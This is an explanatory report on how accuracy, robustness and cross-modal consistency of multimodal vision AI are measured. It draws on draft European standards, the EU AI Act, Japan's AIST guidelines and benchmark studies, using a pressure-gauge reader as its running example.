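A metric's result also depends on its settings. Before reading a dial, a program may have to find it in the picture and draw a box around it. Testers compare this box with the correct one by dividing the area the two boxes share by the total area they cover, a ratio known as intersection over union. A box of the right size that sits 30% of its width too far to the left scores 0.7/1.3, or 0.54. It cuts off nearly a third of the dial, yet counts as correct at the usual threshold of 0.5 and as wrong only at a stricter one such as 0.75. The drafters therefore require testers to report such settings for some methods.

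The draft also requires the calculation of every numerical metric to be fully reproducible. If some classes are much more common than others, testers must use a method that corrects for this, such as balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracies in each class. Balanced accuracy lowers the score of the earlier program that always returns "normal" from 95% to 50%. The Chinese test procedure only warns about this problem in an annex.

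prEN 18281 does not set a minimum level of performance for systems. Its scope covers definitions, guidance, and requirements on calculations and test resources, and its contents page lists no clause on performance thresholds. Clause 7 is to include typical ranges of values for the metrics, but only to help readers interpret their results.

The text is still rough in places. The entry on one tracking metric contains the phrase "X key types of errors", with the X not yet replaced by a number, and according to a note, a later version will put the methods in a more meaningful order.

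### Varied conditions in the draft

The draft's scope acknowledges that its metrics are "point-in-time measurements" under defined test conditions and do not on their own "guarantee stable performance across all deployment contexts or operating conditions". This may be the most important sentence in the draft for a buyer who wants the same behaviour in twenty factories.

The draft recommends that test data be statistically representative of real operating conditions, with an appropriate balance of classes and conditions. It uses "should" for this rather than "shall", the word that marks a requirement in a standard. The binding rules on resources, including the size and diversity of the test data, are in Clause 8. The clause shares page 53 with the entry on tasks that produce video, and the annex begins on page 54, so it takes up less than a page. That leaves little room for rules on how many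 sites to sample or how many photographs to take at each.

The draft standard prEN 18284 is meant to provide further guidance. According to StandICT.eu's *Artificial Intelligence -- Quality and governance of datasets in AI*, it defines metrics and a method for assessing dataset qualities such as representativeness and completeness. A provider would need both this draft and prEN 18281 to justify its choice of photographs.

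One metric in prEN 18281, the Fréchet Inception Distance, compares conditions directly. It uses a pretrained neural network to turn each image into a list of numbers, then compares the averages and spread of these numbers between two sets of images. Testers normally use it to judge generated images, but prEN 18281 also mentions using it to compare a model's training images with those from its actual operation.

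The operator of twenty factories could use the metric to find the sites whose photographs look least like the test set. A large distance would be a good reason to test a site first, but a small one would be weak evidence of safety because the metric summarises the general appearance of the images. A thin reflection across the needle might barely change the distance and still ruin the reading. The metric also does not use correct answers, so it cannot measure how often the model is wrong.

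### A list of tasks and its gaps

A companion draft, prEN 18288, *Artificial Intelligence – Taxonomy of AI tasks in computer vision*, defines the tasks that prEN 18281 measures and gives their variants and competing names. Common names help because two suppliers who both offer "detection" may mean different things. The draft dates from April 2026, and the German enquiry closed on 15 July.

prEN 18288 treats context as a factor in how difficult a task is. Its example is a car that has to detect pedestrians at night, in heavy rain and at high speed, when blur and reflections make detection less accurate than in clear daylight. One task can therefore cover very different scenarios, but the taxonomy sorts tasks and has no matching list of contexts for testers to work through.

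By a count of the two contents pages, prEN 18288 describes 48 tasks, while Clause 7 of prEN 18281 has separate entries for 15 and a general entry for video output. Four of the 48 are multimodal:

- answering questions about an image;
- writing captions for images;
- finding the part of an image that a text describes;
- combining colour images with depth measurements.

None of these has an entry in Clause 7. The gauge reader, which takes a photograph and a question, belongs to the first group. Its provider could treat the pressure as an ordinary number and use a general error metric. For systems that combine vision and language, the drafters expect testers to add methods from EN ISO/IEC 23282, the standard on evaluating language processing. Testing the two parts separately could miss mistakes that arise when they work together, such as reading the correct dial but answering in the wrong unit.

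### Accuracy and robustness split into separate drafts

For broader assessments of robustness, prEN 18281 refers to prEN 18229-2, part of a JTC 21 series on trustworthy AI, but this reference now appears to be out of date. Part 2 originally covered both accuracy and robustness. It combined high-level requirements for all sectors with a method for adapting them to particular uses, according to the Serbian standards institute's entry, *AI trustworthiness framework* (ISS, 2025).

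JTC 21 has since split the subject into separate parts. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* page describes Part 2 as a standard on transparency. DIN, the German standards institute, gives 4 August 2026 as the start date for both Part 4, on accuracy, and Part 5, on robustness, on its *AI trustworthiness framework* project pages. Its page for Part 2 still has the old title above a summary about transparency, so a supplier who claims to follow "prEN 18229-2" should say which version.

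The split matches the Commission's request, which lists accuracy and robustness as separate items, as StandICT.eu's *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements* shows. It should also make it harder to use good accuracy results as a substitute for missing robustness tests. But the two projects start less than 16 months before the first high-risk deadline in December 2027, and prEN 18281 is due to take about a year just to go from the opening of its enquiry to publication. The drafters can presumably reuse text from the combined version, so they could finish a standard by the deadline, though this is far from certain.

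Until the harmonised standards arrive, providers have only provisional help. The *Robustness guideline* from AESIA, the Spanish AI supervisor, offers recommendations but is not legally binding. It too refers to prEN 18229-2 under the old title.

### One declared use, one model with many uses

Under the Act, a high-risk system is judged by its intended purpose, which is the use its provider intends. In the original text of the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), this includes the specific context and conditions of use that the provider gives in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. In effect, the provider defines the scenarios for which it must supply evidence.

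This works well for a purpose-built gauge reader. The provider can limit the use to round dials from 0 to 16 bar, with a fixed camera and a lamp. Photographing the dials with a phone is then outside the declared use. A narrower description is easier to test but gives the buyer less. A provider who advertises a reader for "any gauge" should have to show evidence for a far wider range of gauges.

A general-purpose multimodal model has no comparable description. It may translate menus, write software and read dials, and its supplier cannot test it everywhere it will be used. The Act therefore places the Article 15 duty on the provider of the high-risk system, usually the company that builds the product.

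| Party | In the gauge example | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a general-purpose model | The company that trains the multimodal model | Document the model and tell builders about its capabilities and limits |
| Provider of the high-risk system | The company that builds and sells the gauge reader | Meet Article 15 for the declared use, declare the accuracy and complete the conformity assessment |
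| First provider of a system that another company turns into a high-risk one | The seller of a chat assistant that a builder adapts to guard a boiler | Supply documentation, known failure modes and access for testing, unless it has clearly ruled out such a change |
| Deployer | The boiler-house operator | Follow the instructions and monitor the system in use |

Suppliers of the most capable models, those with "systemic risk", have further duties on evaluation, serious incidents and cybersecurity. These duties target large-scale harm, and none requires a supplier to show that its model reads dials equally well at every site.

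The builder knows the boiler house but may know very little about the model inside its product. It usually cannot inspect the training data, and a supplier's update can suddenly change the readings. To reduce this problem, the Omnibus's new Article 25(4) requires the builder and the supplier of a model or component to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the builder needs to comply. Breaching these duties can now lead to a fine.

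A good agreement would fix the model version, require advance notice of any update and let the builder repeat its tests before switching. It could also require the supplier to disclose known weaknesses, such as the sensitivity to misleading text in images that *REVAL* found. But the Act leaves the details to the parties, and a small builder may have little bargaining power against a large model company.

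Article 25 leaves two gaps. First, the original provider of an AI system owes a later builder no documentation under Article 25(2) if it has clearly specified that nobody may change the system into a high-risk one. Article 25(4) has no such exception, but a supplier whose terms forbid high-risk use is unlikely to sign an agreement that supports it. Second, Article 25(4) exempts free and open-source tools but not general-purpose models, and it is hard to see how the developer of an open model would make a written agreement with everyone who downloads it.

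The division between vision systems and general-purpose models also affects outside assessors. The Omnibus introduces codes for the kinds of AI that an assessment body may handle. One code covers systems that process images and video but excludes generative and general-purpose AI, and another covers systems based on general-purpose models. Two systems that read the same gauges with the same accuracy may therefore need assessors with different qualifications if one uses a purpose-built vision model and the other uses a general multimodal model.

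### Should a standard fix the numbers?

Article 9 of the Act already requires providers to test a high-risk system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that they have defined in advance and that suit its intended purpose. The dispute is over whether each provider should choose the values, following a process laid down in the standard, or whether the standard should set them.

Supporters of fixed values can argue that if a standard prescribes only a process, a provider might choose a threshold its product already meets, write a plausible justification and gain the presumption of conformity. Two gauge-reading systems, one right 90% of the time and the other 99%, could both conform. Buyers could compare the declared figures, but small firms rarely have the staff to check whether the tests were equally hard. A fixed minimum gives assessors a clear requirement to enforce and protects buyers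 who cannot negotiate.

The case for specifying a process rather than a fixed accuracy figure starts with the variety of uses. JTC 21's drafters work mostly on horizontal standards, which apply across sectors, and no single figure could suit a boiler alarm, a scanner and a lift. A figure that is ambitious when drafting starts may also be easy to reach by the time the standard appears, and providers would then have little legal reason to do better. Finally, deciding how many wrong readings people near a boiler should tolerate is partly a political choice, and technical committees have no obvious mandate to make it.

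An accuracy figure also means little without a fixed test. Suppose a model reads 99% of clean dials and 80% of dirty ones correctly. It scores about 98% on a test set with 5% dirty dials and 89.5% on one with equal shares of both, so with a pass mark of 95% it passes the first test and fails the second. Publishing one official test set would remove this difference, but developers could then train their models on it, deliberately or by accident.

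A process requirement can still be specific. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025), which examines robustness standards under the AI Act, breaks a robustness claim into three parts: which aspect of performance should stay stable, which disturbances it must withstand, and in which environment. The relevant disturbances depend on the use, the data and the model. The Commission recognises in its request that providers need at least a range of technical options to choose from, but according to *Lost in Vagueness*, the planned horizontal standards lack that detail. The paper proposes layered standards that incorporate the context.

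For cybersecurity, JTC 21 is trying an approach between the two positions. Its draft prEN 18282 is to provide objective criteria for judging whether a technical solution is suitable. A similar rule for accuracy could let the provider choose the tolerance, the failure rate and the list of sites, but require it to do so before the test so that it can't base them on the results. The provider would then have to publish the worst result as well as the average.

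The case for fixed values is strongest in standards for one type of product, where the drafters know what a mistake can do. A standard for all computer vision could not sensibly set such values, but one for gauge readers on pressure equipment could set a maximum error in bar, a maximum failure rate and the lighting in which both apply. The Omnibus makes room for product-specific standards, since the Commission must now request standards that help companies comply with the AI Act and the product laws together.

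## Japan's quality guidelines for multimodal AI

Japan already has guidelines for systems like the gauge reader. The National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST), a public research institute, published *マルチモーダル AI 品質マネジメントガイドライン* ("Multimodal AI Quality Management Guidelines") on 30 March 2026. The guidelines mainly cover generative systems that receive text and still images and produce text. They exclude agents that act repeatedly on their own or change anything outside the system.

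According to *AIセーフティに関する取り組み* (大岩, 2026), in 2018 AIST set up the committee that wrote its guidelines, with quality managers and AI developers from more than ten Japanese companies. The committee has met almost weekly since. 大岩 is deputy director of an AIST research institute and sits on the committee. Other members work for Toyota, Hitachi, Fujitsu and Honda's research arm, but they contributed as individual engineers, not as representatives of their employers. The guidelines are for people who plan, build, buy, test or audit multimodal systems.

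The guidelines are voluntary, and even the rules called normative bind only companies that adopt them. AIST wants pass criteria expressed as numbers, with confidence intervals where necessary, but sets no values itself. A boiler-house operator who wants to rely on the guidelines therefore has to put them in the contract, along with specific values for the pass criteria.

### From the boiler house to the test photographs

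The guidelines build on two earlier ones from AIST, *機械学習品質マネジメントガイドライン* (2023) for machine learning and *生成 AI 品質マネジメントガイドライン* (2025) for generative AI. All three start with what the user needs from the whole system, which AIST calls quality in use. The next layer, external quality, is what the model has to deliver to meet those needs. Internal quality covers what developers can check and improve, such as the test data.

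For the gauge reader, quality in use might mean that no boiler runs above its pressure limit unnoticed. The external requirement could be that the model misses at most one excessive reading in a thousand. An internal requirement would be that the test photographs include dirty dials.

AIST divides external quality into risk avoidance, AI performance, fairness, privacy and AI security. Risk avoidance concerns harmful individual mistakes, while AI performance is closer to average usefulness. A model that reads boiler gauges can do well on AI performance but badly on risk avoidance if its few errors are all on overheated boilers. In a footnote, AIST defers the security of multimodal AI to the next edition, so this one gives buyers no method for dealing with misleading stickers next to a dial.

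### Agreement between the picture and the words

The main new idea is a scale for how well a system connects words with what a picture shows. The Japanese term, 照応, comes from linguistics, where it describes how a pronoun refers back to a noun. "Grounding" is a reasonable English equivalent.

| Level | What the system has to match | Example for the gauge reader |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Whether an object is there, and what kind it is | The photograph shows a pressure gauge |
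| 2 | Which attribute belongs to which object | The red rim belongs to the gauge on the left |
| 3 | How objects relate to each other or to the frame | The needle is between the marks for 4 and 5 |
| 4 | An abstract judgement about the situation | The boiler needs attention |

AIST recommends choosing the lowest level the job requires and using Level 4 only when unavoidable. The scale applies only to what both pictures and text can express, such as position, number and colour. A photograph cannot show when somebody last calibrated the gauge, so a question about calibration belongs in a separate test. This separation is sensible because a system could otherwise fail for missing information that was never in the picture.

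The levels don't specify a tolerance, so the operator would have to add a numerical limit. For example, if the true pressure is 4.2 bar and the system outputs 4.8, it has found the right dial and placed the needle between the right marks, but the error is six times the 0.1 bar that the operator allows.

The role of the levels in the final decision is also not entirely clear. In the guidelines, AIST bases the final pass or fail on grounding. In slides dated less than two months later, *マルチモーダルAIのセーフティと共通基盤* (2026), 大岩 bases it on the five external characteristics and uses the levels to diagnose faults. He warns that a system can reach its grounding level and still make an unsafe judgement or state something too confidently. His version is better for a buyer, who mostly cares about the consequences of a wrong reading.

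Stability gets much less attention. It appears in the list of internal qualities, but there is no procedure for sending the same photograph several times and no limit on how much the answers may differ. AIST's older *Machine Learning Quality Management Guideline* (third English edition, January 2023) defines stability as responding as expected to inputs outside the datasets. At the middle level, developers test the model on data with a little noise added, and at the top level they need a formal guarantee. Both requirements concern changed inputs, so a model that gives different answers to the same photograph could still meet them.

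AIST requires a detailed log of the input, the prompt version, the model version, the settings and the reason for the final decision. The log should let an engineer retrace a result under the same conditions. This helps explain why readings differ from one day to the next, but doesn't prevent it.

### A model bought from another supplier

Most companies will buy the model and reach it only through an interface, so AIST applies the pass or fail decision to the whole system. Companies then achieve quality mainly through the software around the model, which can check whether a photograph is sharp, look up reference documents, inspect the answer and pass doubtful cases to a person.

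In the boiler house, such software could look up the gauge's range and reject a reading of 23 bar from a dial that ends at 16, but it could not catch a reading of 7 bar when the true pressure is 9, because both are plausible. Such checks remove absurd answers, but the remaining errors depend on the model.

How much a buyer can repair also depends on how the supplier built the model. In a modular design, a separate program encodes the image and a connecting layer passes the result to a language model. A developer with access can retrain just that layer, although this apparently small change can affect grounding at Levels 2 and 3. A native design handles images and text in one model, and changing it often means retraining the whole model. A hybrid falls between the two. The boiler-house operator has access only to an interface and so cannot retrain any of these designs.

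The buyer therefore depends on what the supplier discloses. AIST's *機械学習品質マネジメントにおける AI の新潮流への対応*, an annex to the machine-learning guidelines, advises companies to prefer suppliers who provide enough information for quality management, whether the model is free or paid. The multimodal guidelines list what to ask for, including the nature of the training data, known failures, unsuitable uses and the loss function. A large customer might get some of this information, though a small one probably won't get the loss function.

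AIST wants the parties' contract to cover notice of new versions, re-evaluation duties, joint investigation of serious incidents and who pays for repairs. The EU's AI Act requires a written agreement for high-risk systems but leaves much of the content open, so a European builder could use this list.

When anything changes, the company should run a regression test to check that what used to work still does, and it should have a way to return to the old version. The test has to compare the two versions photograph by photograph, because an average score can hide new errors. AIST pointed out in the older guidelines that an updated model can misjudge an input it used to get right even when overall quality has improved, and that industrial users may find this hard to accept.

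### Bridge inspection as a worked case

The guidelines include three fictional use cases: product descriptions for an online shop, inspection of bridges and tunnels, and moderation of social media posts. The inspection case is most similar to the gauge reader. In it, a system looks at photographs of a structure, sometimes with drawings and old records, and writes up what it finds. A person checks the text and makes the decision.

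AIST distinguishes two kinds of user. A new inspector needs the system to name visible defects and say where they are, which mainly requires Levels 1 and 2. A chief engineer needs help with combinations of defects, changes since the last inspection and repair priorities, which requires Levels 2 and 3 and sometimes an abstract judgement. The same photograph of a crack should therefore produce different text for each, so the company has to decide who the user is before it designs the test.

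For the new inspector, testers compare the presence, position and name of each defect with the correct answer. In both versions, they also check whether the picture supports each sentence of the text. If the system compares photographs from two years, they check that it has matched the same part of the bridge. These checks would work well for gauges too. But the case includes no results or sample sizes, so it illustrates the approach without testing it.

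### Attributes, combinations and data

The older guidelines offer a more exact way to decide which conditions to test. AIST wrote them for supervised learning, where a model learns from examples with known answers. The first step is to analyse the conditions the system will meet. For a program that recognises traffic lights, the attributes include the colour of the light, the time of day and the weather, each with a few possible values. "Red light on a clear night" is one combination. Vehicle engineers describe scenarios similarly.

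Developers find the attributes by asking what could go wrong and by looking at early data to see what varies. They also remove combinations that cannot occur. AIST gives the example of a developer in Tokyo, who can drop snow in summer. Snow in spring is rare but does occur, and it may matter for safety.

Next, developers choose which combinations to cover. If there are only 10 or 20, they can include them all. With more attributes, the total can reach thousands or millions, so developers cover smaller combinations instead, such as "rain at night". One photograph can cover several of these. For example, one of a red light on a rainy night covers "red at night", "red in rain" and "rain at night".

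How thoroughly developers must cover combinations of attributes depends on the risk. AIST's guidelines define seven safety levels, of which the upper four correspond to levels in existing industrial safety standards. At the lower end, developers cover the major risk factors and their serious combinations. One step up, they should in principle pair every value of the most important risk factors with every value of the other attributes. At Level 1, the lowest of the upper four, they set a stricter rule, such as covering all pairs or all combinations of three. For Levels 2 to 4, where a mistake could do the most harm, the guidelines only note that further requirements need study.

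Finally, developers check the data against the plan. Every chosen combination needs enough examples, and attributes outside the plan should not be skewed within any combination. For example, if all the night photographs of gauges came from factory 7, a test could not separate the effect of darkness from the effect of that factory. If data are too scarce, developers may loosen the plan, but they have to record what they still need to check in tests of the whole system. AIST's *Reference Guide to Machine Learning Quality Management* (2022) includes forms for planning and recording this work.

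### Six attributes of a gauge photograph

The method is easy to try on the gauge reader. Suppose the operator names six attributes and gives each four values.

| Attribute | Values |
|---|---|
| Lighting | daylight, lamp, near darkness, low sun |
| Angle | straight on, 20°, 40°, 60° |
| Dirt | clean, dusty, oily, fogged |
| Gauge type | 0–6 bar, 0–10 bar, 0–16 bar, double scale in bar and psi |
| Camera | old phone, new phone, tablet, helmet camera |
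| Distance | 30 cm, 1 m, 2 m, 4 m |

There are 4⁶, or 4,096, combinations. The Chinese test procedure requires at least 200 photographs per capability, and a set of 200 can cover at most 4.9% of the combinations.

Covering every pair of values takes far fewer photographs. Six attributes form 15 pairs, and each pair has 16 combinations of values, for a total of 240. One photograph covers 15 of them, so a plan needs at least 16 photographs.

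Sixteen photographs are not enough for six attributes. In a plan of that size, each pair of values would appear exactly once, so no two photographs could share more than one value. But each photograph would share its lighting with three others, its angle with another three, and so on. Six attributes would require 18 other photographs, and there are only 15, so the minimum is at least 17. Twenty-eight are enough, because the tester can cover five attributes with 16 photographs, tie each camera to its own distance, and then add 12 photographs for the missing pairs of camera and distance.

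| Combinations to cover | Number of them | Photographs needed |
|---|---|---|
| Every two values | 240 | between 17 and 28 |
| Every three values | 1,280 | 64 |
| Every four values | 3,840 | at least 256 |
| All six values | 4,096 | 4,096 |

A test plan that covers every pair of conditions can still miss failures that need three. Suppose the model can read a fogged dial in low sun, a dial in low sun at 60° and a fogged dial at 60°, but can't find the needle when all three conditions occur together. Lighting, angle and dirt have 64 combinations, and a plan of 28 photographs includes at most 28 of them, so the model could easily pass without being tested on the combination that makes it fail.

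With 64 well-chosen photographs, every combination of three values appears once. An operator who can take 200 photographs could therefore photograph each of the 64 setups three times, on different days, and have eight photographs left over. This is far better than taking 200 photographs of whatever is convenient. The evidence for any single combination is still weak, because a model that fails half the time under those conditions would get all three photographs right one time in eight.

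When the model misreads a photograph, the tester doesn't yet know which condition caused the error. The next step is to retake the photograph several times, changing one attribute each time. If cleaning the glass fixes the reading and changing the camera does not, dirt is part of the problem.

### Planned photographs and random ones

A balanced test plan does not measure how often the model fails in use, because a quarter of its photographs show fogged dials, while the real share may be 5%.

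Random photographs have the opposite weakness, because they can miss rare combinations. If 5% of dials are fogged and workers independently take 5% of photographs at 60°, only about one photograph in 400 shows both. A random sample of 200 will miss that pair about 61% of the time. AIST describes this as a conflict between coverage and uniformity. Snow falls in Tokyo on only a day or two a year, so a car's AI needs extra snow pictures for safety, but a shop's sales forecast trained heavily on snowy days might be less accurate on all other days.

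The operator should probably keep two test sets, the planned one to find where the model fails and the random one to estimate the failure rate that belongs in a contract. Combining their results would make them unsuitable for either purpose.

### How much of the method remains

The multimodal guidelines keep the structure of the older ones. AIST again names problem analysis and the coverage and uniformity of datasets among the internal qualities, and refers readers to the earlier documents for detailed procedures. Problem analysis now deals with users, situations, pass criteria, the grounding level and forbidden failures, and no longer includes a table of attributes and values or a rule about pairs or triples.

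According to 大岩, developers in older machine learning could design the data and tests to match the specification. A foundation model does not match anyone's specification, so the emphasis for generative AI moved to safeguards around the model. 大岩 considers image handling in the multimodal systems companies now build closer to the older kind of machine learning, because developers often feed in data from one field.

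That is a good reason to drop the rules on training data for a bought model, but a weak reason to drop coverage of test data, because a test plan works the same way whoever trained the model. AIST itself notes that evaluation data are one of the few things a buyer can design directly.

The guidelines still include useful advice on test data, which should cover both typical and difficult cases, with near misses that differ in one detail. In the moderation example, testers keep the picture and change only the caption to reverse the correct verdict. A gauge tester could similarly swap "left" for "right" in a question about two dials. Under the guidelines, operators should also watch for changes in shooting conditions, resolution, image compression, vocabulary and writing style. A company could turn that list into attributes and apply the older method to them, which the new guidelines do not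 prohibit.

### Attributes that nobody named

The method's strength is that it leaves a record of the test conditions. A buyer can read the table, notice that it includes no cracked dials and ask for some to be added. A statement such as "We tested under varied conditions" would not reveal that gap. The table can also serve as the list of scenarios that a guarantee covers.

A test plan covers only the attributes somebody thought to list. Many gauges, for example, have a second needle that marks the highest pressure so far. If the operator forgets to list it, the plan can cover every pair and triple of listed values without testing whether the model reads the wrong needle. Even listed attributes can be left out of the count. For a shop's sales forecast, AIST lists five kinds of day, five of weather, seven times of day, four seasons and whether there is an event nearby. It gives the total as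 700 combinations, but that omits the event, which doubles the total to 1,400.

Dividing an attribute into values also leaves gaps between them. A model might read dials correctly at 40° and 60° but fail at 50°, where the rim casts a shadow across the scale.

Random photographs from real use give some protection against gaps in the table. If 2% of them show a second needle, a sample of 200 will include at least one such photograph about 98% of the time. For something that appears in one photograph in a thousand, the chance is 18%. The operator would have to find such rare cases during use and add them to the table.

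Free text joined with arbitrary images is much harder, mainly because it is difficult to know which attributes of a sentence matter. For example, "Is the left one higher than yesterday?" depends on three things that are not properties of the text or the image alone: whether the picture shows two gauges, whether "left" means the worker's left or the picture's, and whether the model has yesterday's reading. The number of combinations is a smaller obstacle. Four more attributes for the question, such as language, length, spelling and unit, would raise the total to more than a million, but a plan for all pairs would still need only a few dozen examples.

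The grounding levels could help here, since a tester can at least include questions that need each level. 大岩 doubts that shared datasets are enough to test application-level performance, because the range of possible inputs is too large, and has more hope for shared test environments. 大岩 says AIST's projects include photorealistic 3D models of about 50 Japanese homes in which testers can adjust the clutter. A similar simulator for boiler houses could easily produce all 4,096 combinations, although somebody would still have to name the attributes and check that simulated fog causes the same model errors as real fog.

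The builder of a gauge reader can eliminate most of the text attributes by fixing the question in the app and letting workers supply only the photograph. The supplier of a general assistant cannot do this, because customers buy it to ask whatever they like.

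## The same content shown as text and as an image

Even if a company's app always words a question the same way, the same facts can reach the model in several forms. A maintenance record might arrive as typed text from a database, a scan of a printed page, or a mixture of the two. A buyer would expect the same answer each time. Researchers test this by giving a model one question in several forms and comparing the answers.

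### One question in three forms

*Same Content, Different Answers* (van Sprang, Samson and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 multimodal models, and none answered consistently across text and images. Each model received every question as typed text, as an image of that text, and with one part typed and the other shown as an image. The images showed black letters in a plain font on a white background, at 200 dots per inch.

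Three of the four question sets already existed: MMLU (exam questions from many subjects), ARC (school science) and GSM-Symbolic (arithmetic word problems). The researchers generated the fourth, SOEBench, which has 150 puzzles built from equations such as 2A + B = 15. No model could have seen these puzzles in training.

A wrong answer to a question shown as an image might only mean that the model misread a letter, so van Sprang and colleagues also asked each model to copy out the text in the image. They counted only the questions that the model had copied without a wrong letter or digit.

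Their consistency score is the share of questions to which a model gives the same answer in all three forms. GPT-5-mini scored highest, at 90.7%, just ahead of Claude Haiku 4.5 at 90.3%. Phi-4, a small open model, scored 14.9%, and DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny came last with 6.6%. Misreading explains very little of the inconsistency. When the researchers put the miscopied questions back in, GPT-5-mini's score stayed the same and Phi-4's fell by less than half a point.

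Whether a model answered correctly often depended on the form of the question. Phi-4 solved 85.9% of the arithmetic problems in at least one form but only 36.7% in all three. Most models did best with typed text, but Phi-4 solved more of the equation puzzles from pictures (17.3%) than from text (13.3%).

All the models were fairly small, and the researchers turned extended reasoning off or down where they could, so companies' best models may do better. Size alone didn't help much. InternVL3 scored 78.4% with 14 billion parameters and 80.8% with 78 billion.

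### Fonts, colours and resolution

In a second test, the researchers made ten pictures of each of 1,085 MMLU questions. Nine covered every combination of three fonts and three resolutions, and the tenth used coloured letters. A model counted as consistent on a question only if all ten pictures and the typed text led to the same answer.

| Model | MMLU, three forms | MMLU sample, eleven forms |
|---|---|---|
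| GPT-5-mini | 85.8% | 67.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84.5% | 65.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 83.3% | 69.4% |
| InternVL3-14B | 81.7% | 72.1% |

The order of these four models is almost reversed in the second column. Agreement falls partly because more forms give a model more chances to change its answer. If a model departs from its usual answer 2% of the time, independently for each form, its answers will match across all three forms on 94% of questions but across all eleven on only 80%. A standard that sets a minimum level of agreement must therefore also specify the number of forms.

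Resolution affected the models differently. At 50 DPI, which people could still read, Claude Haiku 4.5 copied only 57.4% of the questions perfectly, compared with 94.3% at 200 DPI. On correctly copied questions, its agreement was about the same at both resolutions, but GPT-5-mini's fell from 84.0% to 75.1%. A sharper camera might be enough to fix Haiku's copying errors, but checking that the text is legible would not catch GPT-5-mini's drop in agreement.

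Fonts made little difference, and there is only limited evidence that colour mattered more. Every model did better with at least one of the six colours than with black, but with six colours to choose from, that is likely to happen by chance. Each question appeared in only one colour, so each colour had about 180 questions, and at 82% accuracy the margin of error is nearly 6 points. Qwen2.5-VL-32B's gain from red letters, from 81.9% to 86.8%, is within that margin.

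### Three measures and two rankings

Testers can summarise such results in at least three ways. Agreement is the share of items for which the model gives the same answer in every form. The all-correct rate is the share it answers correctly in every form. The difference in accuracy is the overall score in one form minus the overall score in another.

Suppose two models each report the pressure on five gauges, once from typed descriptions of the needles' positions and once from photographs.

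| True pressure (bar) | A, description | A, photograph | B, description | B, photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 7 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| 9 | 8 | 8 | 9 | 6 |

| Measure | Model A | Model B | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 100% | 80% | A |
| All-correct rate | 60% | 80% | B |
| Difference in accuracy | 0 points | 20 points | A |

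Model B is more accurate than Model A whether it is given descriptions or photographs, but two of the three consistency measures favour Model A. A supplier who chose the measure after the test could make either model look more consistent.

DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny gave matching answers to about 20% of the arithmetic problems but got only about 0.2% right in all three forms, so nearly all of that agreement was on wrong answers.

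Comparing accuracy across forms can also miss much of a model's inconsistency. On the equation puzzles, Mistral-Small scored 60.7% with text, 62.0% in the mixed form and 62.0% with pictures, but it gave the same answer in all three forms to only 41.3% of the puzzles. It solved 82% in at least one form. A model can reach similar totals by solving different items in each form, just as it can score 90% on each of two wordings while missing different items.

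A standard for gauge readers should probably put the all-correct rate first, because the operator needs correct readings from both text and images. Agreement is still useful when nobody knows the correct answers, because testers can measure it without them.

### Sound, and the direction of the question

Some deployments add sound, such as a microphone that records a pump. *XModBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests models that accept text, images and audio. It has 10,220 multiple-choice items, each with a context and four possible answers, for example a picture of a barking dog and four recordings. Every item has six versions, one for each way of putting the context in one modality and the answers in another, for a total of 61,320 questions.

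| Context → answers | People | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen2.5-Omni |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision → text | 95.6% | 88.6% | 76.3% |
| Text → vision | 91.8% | 79.8% | 59.6% |
| Audio → text | 92.4% | 71.0% | 62.0% |
| Text → audio | 91.1% | 64.4% | 55.4% |
| Vision → audio | 86.4% | 60.8% | 50.5% |
| Audio → vision | 91.5% | 58.9% | 48.0% |

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest average of the models tested on all six versions, at 70.6%, compared with 91.5% for people. Audio was the hardest modality. Replacing text with audio lowered Gemini's score by about 24 points on average, which Wang and colleagues report as −49, the sum of two differences.

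Results also depend on the direction of the task. Gemini did 8.8 points better when it saw a picture and chose among four texts than when it read a text and chose among four pictures. For Qwen2.5-Omni, an open model, the gap was nearly 17 points. The paper's discussion and results table disagree about the direction of this gap. The two tasks are not equally hard, because the first involves one picture and the second involves four. People also did 3.8 points better on the first task, so only the rest of the gap is clearly a weakness of the models.

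A worker using a maintenance system may photograph a part and ask for its name, or type the name and ask which of four photographs shows it. In one example from *XModBench*, Gemini recognised the sound of a didgeridoo when the answers were words but couldn't pick out the instrument when they were pictures. A supplier who tests only whether a model can name a photographed part has little evidence about whether it can pick the right photograph from a name.

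A model can score consistently across the six versions and still perform poorly. PandaGPT had the most consistent scores, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, but its average was 24.7%, about what guessing among four answers would give.

More information can make a model perform worse. With both sound and vision as context, the older Gemini 2.0 Flash fell from 85.2% to 79.8%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro improved by about 1 point over vision alone.

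### When the answer lies in one place

The tests so far treat text and images as interchangeable, but in practice a model often receives an image and a text that contain different information. A worker might submit a photograph of a dial together with yesterday's log entry. The photograph shows the current pressure, the log contains the last calibration date, and determining whether the pressure has risen requires both the photograph and the log.

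*MIBench* (Miao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested all three cases. For questions about a picture, it kept the picture fixed and paired it with five texts: a correct hint, a description of the whole picture, a description of part of it, an unrelated text, and a misleading hint. For questions about a text, it varied the picture in the same way. A model counted as consistent if it chose the same answer all five times.

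The leading commercial models managed this on about 80% of the questions about a text but on only about 50% of those about a picture. Miao and colleagues tested these models on a subset with 100 items of each type, so each figure has a margin of error of 8 to 10 points, far smaller than the gap between them. Accuracy was also higher for text than for pictures. Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 87.2% when the answer was in the text, 71.7% when it was in the picture and 81.0% when the question required both. GPT-5.2 scored 80.0%, 64.0% and 70.0%.

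A model that can't work out the answer from the picture can reasonably follow a hint, even if that changes its answer. But it counts as inconsistent if it follows both the correct hint and the misleading one, so some of the gap may exist because the picture questions were harder.

The finding is worrying for the gauge reader, though, because a model that lets the log influence its reading could hide a dangerous rise in pressure. If the log records 4 bar and the needle points to 7, the answer has to be 7. *REVAL* found a related weakness to misleading text inside images. A standard should therefore require the supplier to state which source the system uses for each kind of question, and what it does when the sources conflict. Reporting the conflict to a worker would often be better than silently picking one source.

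### Rewording the question

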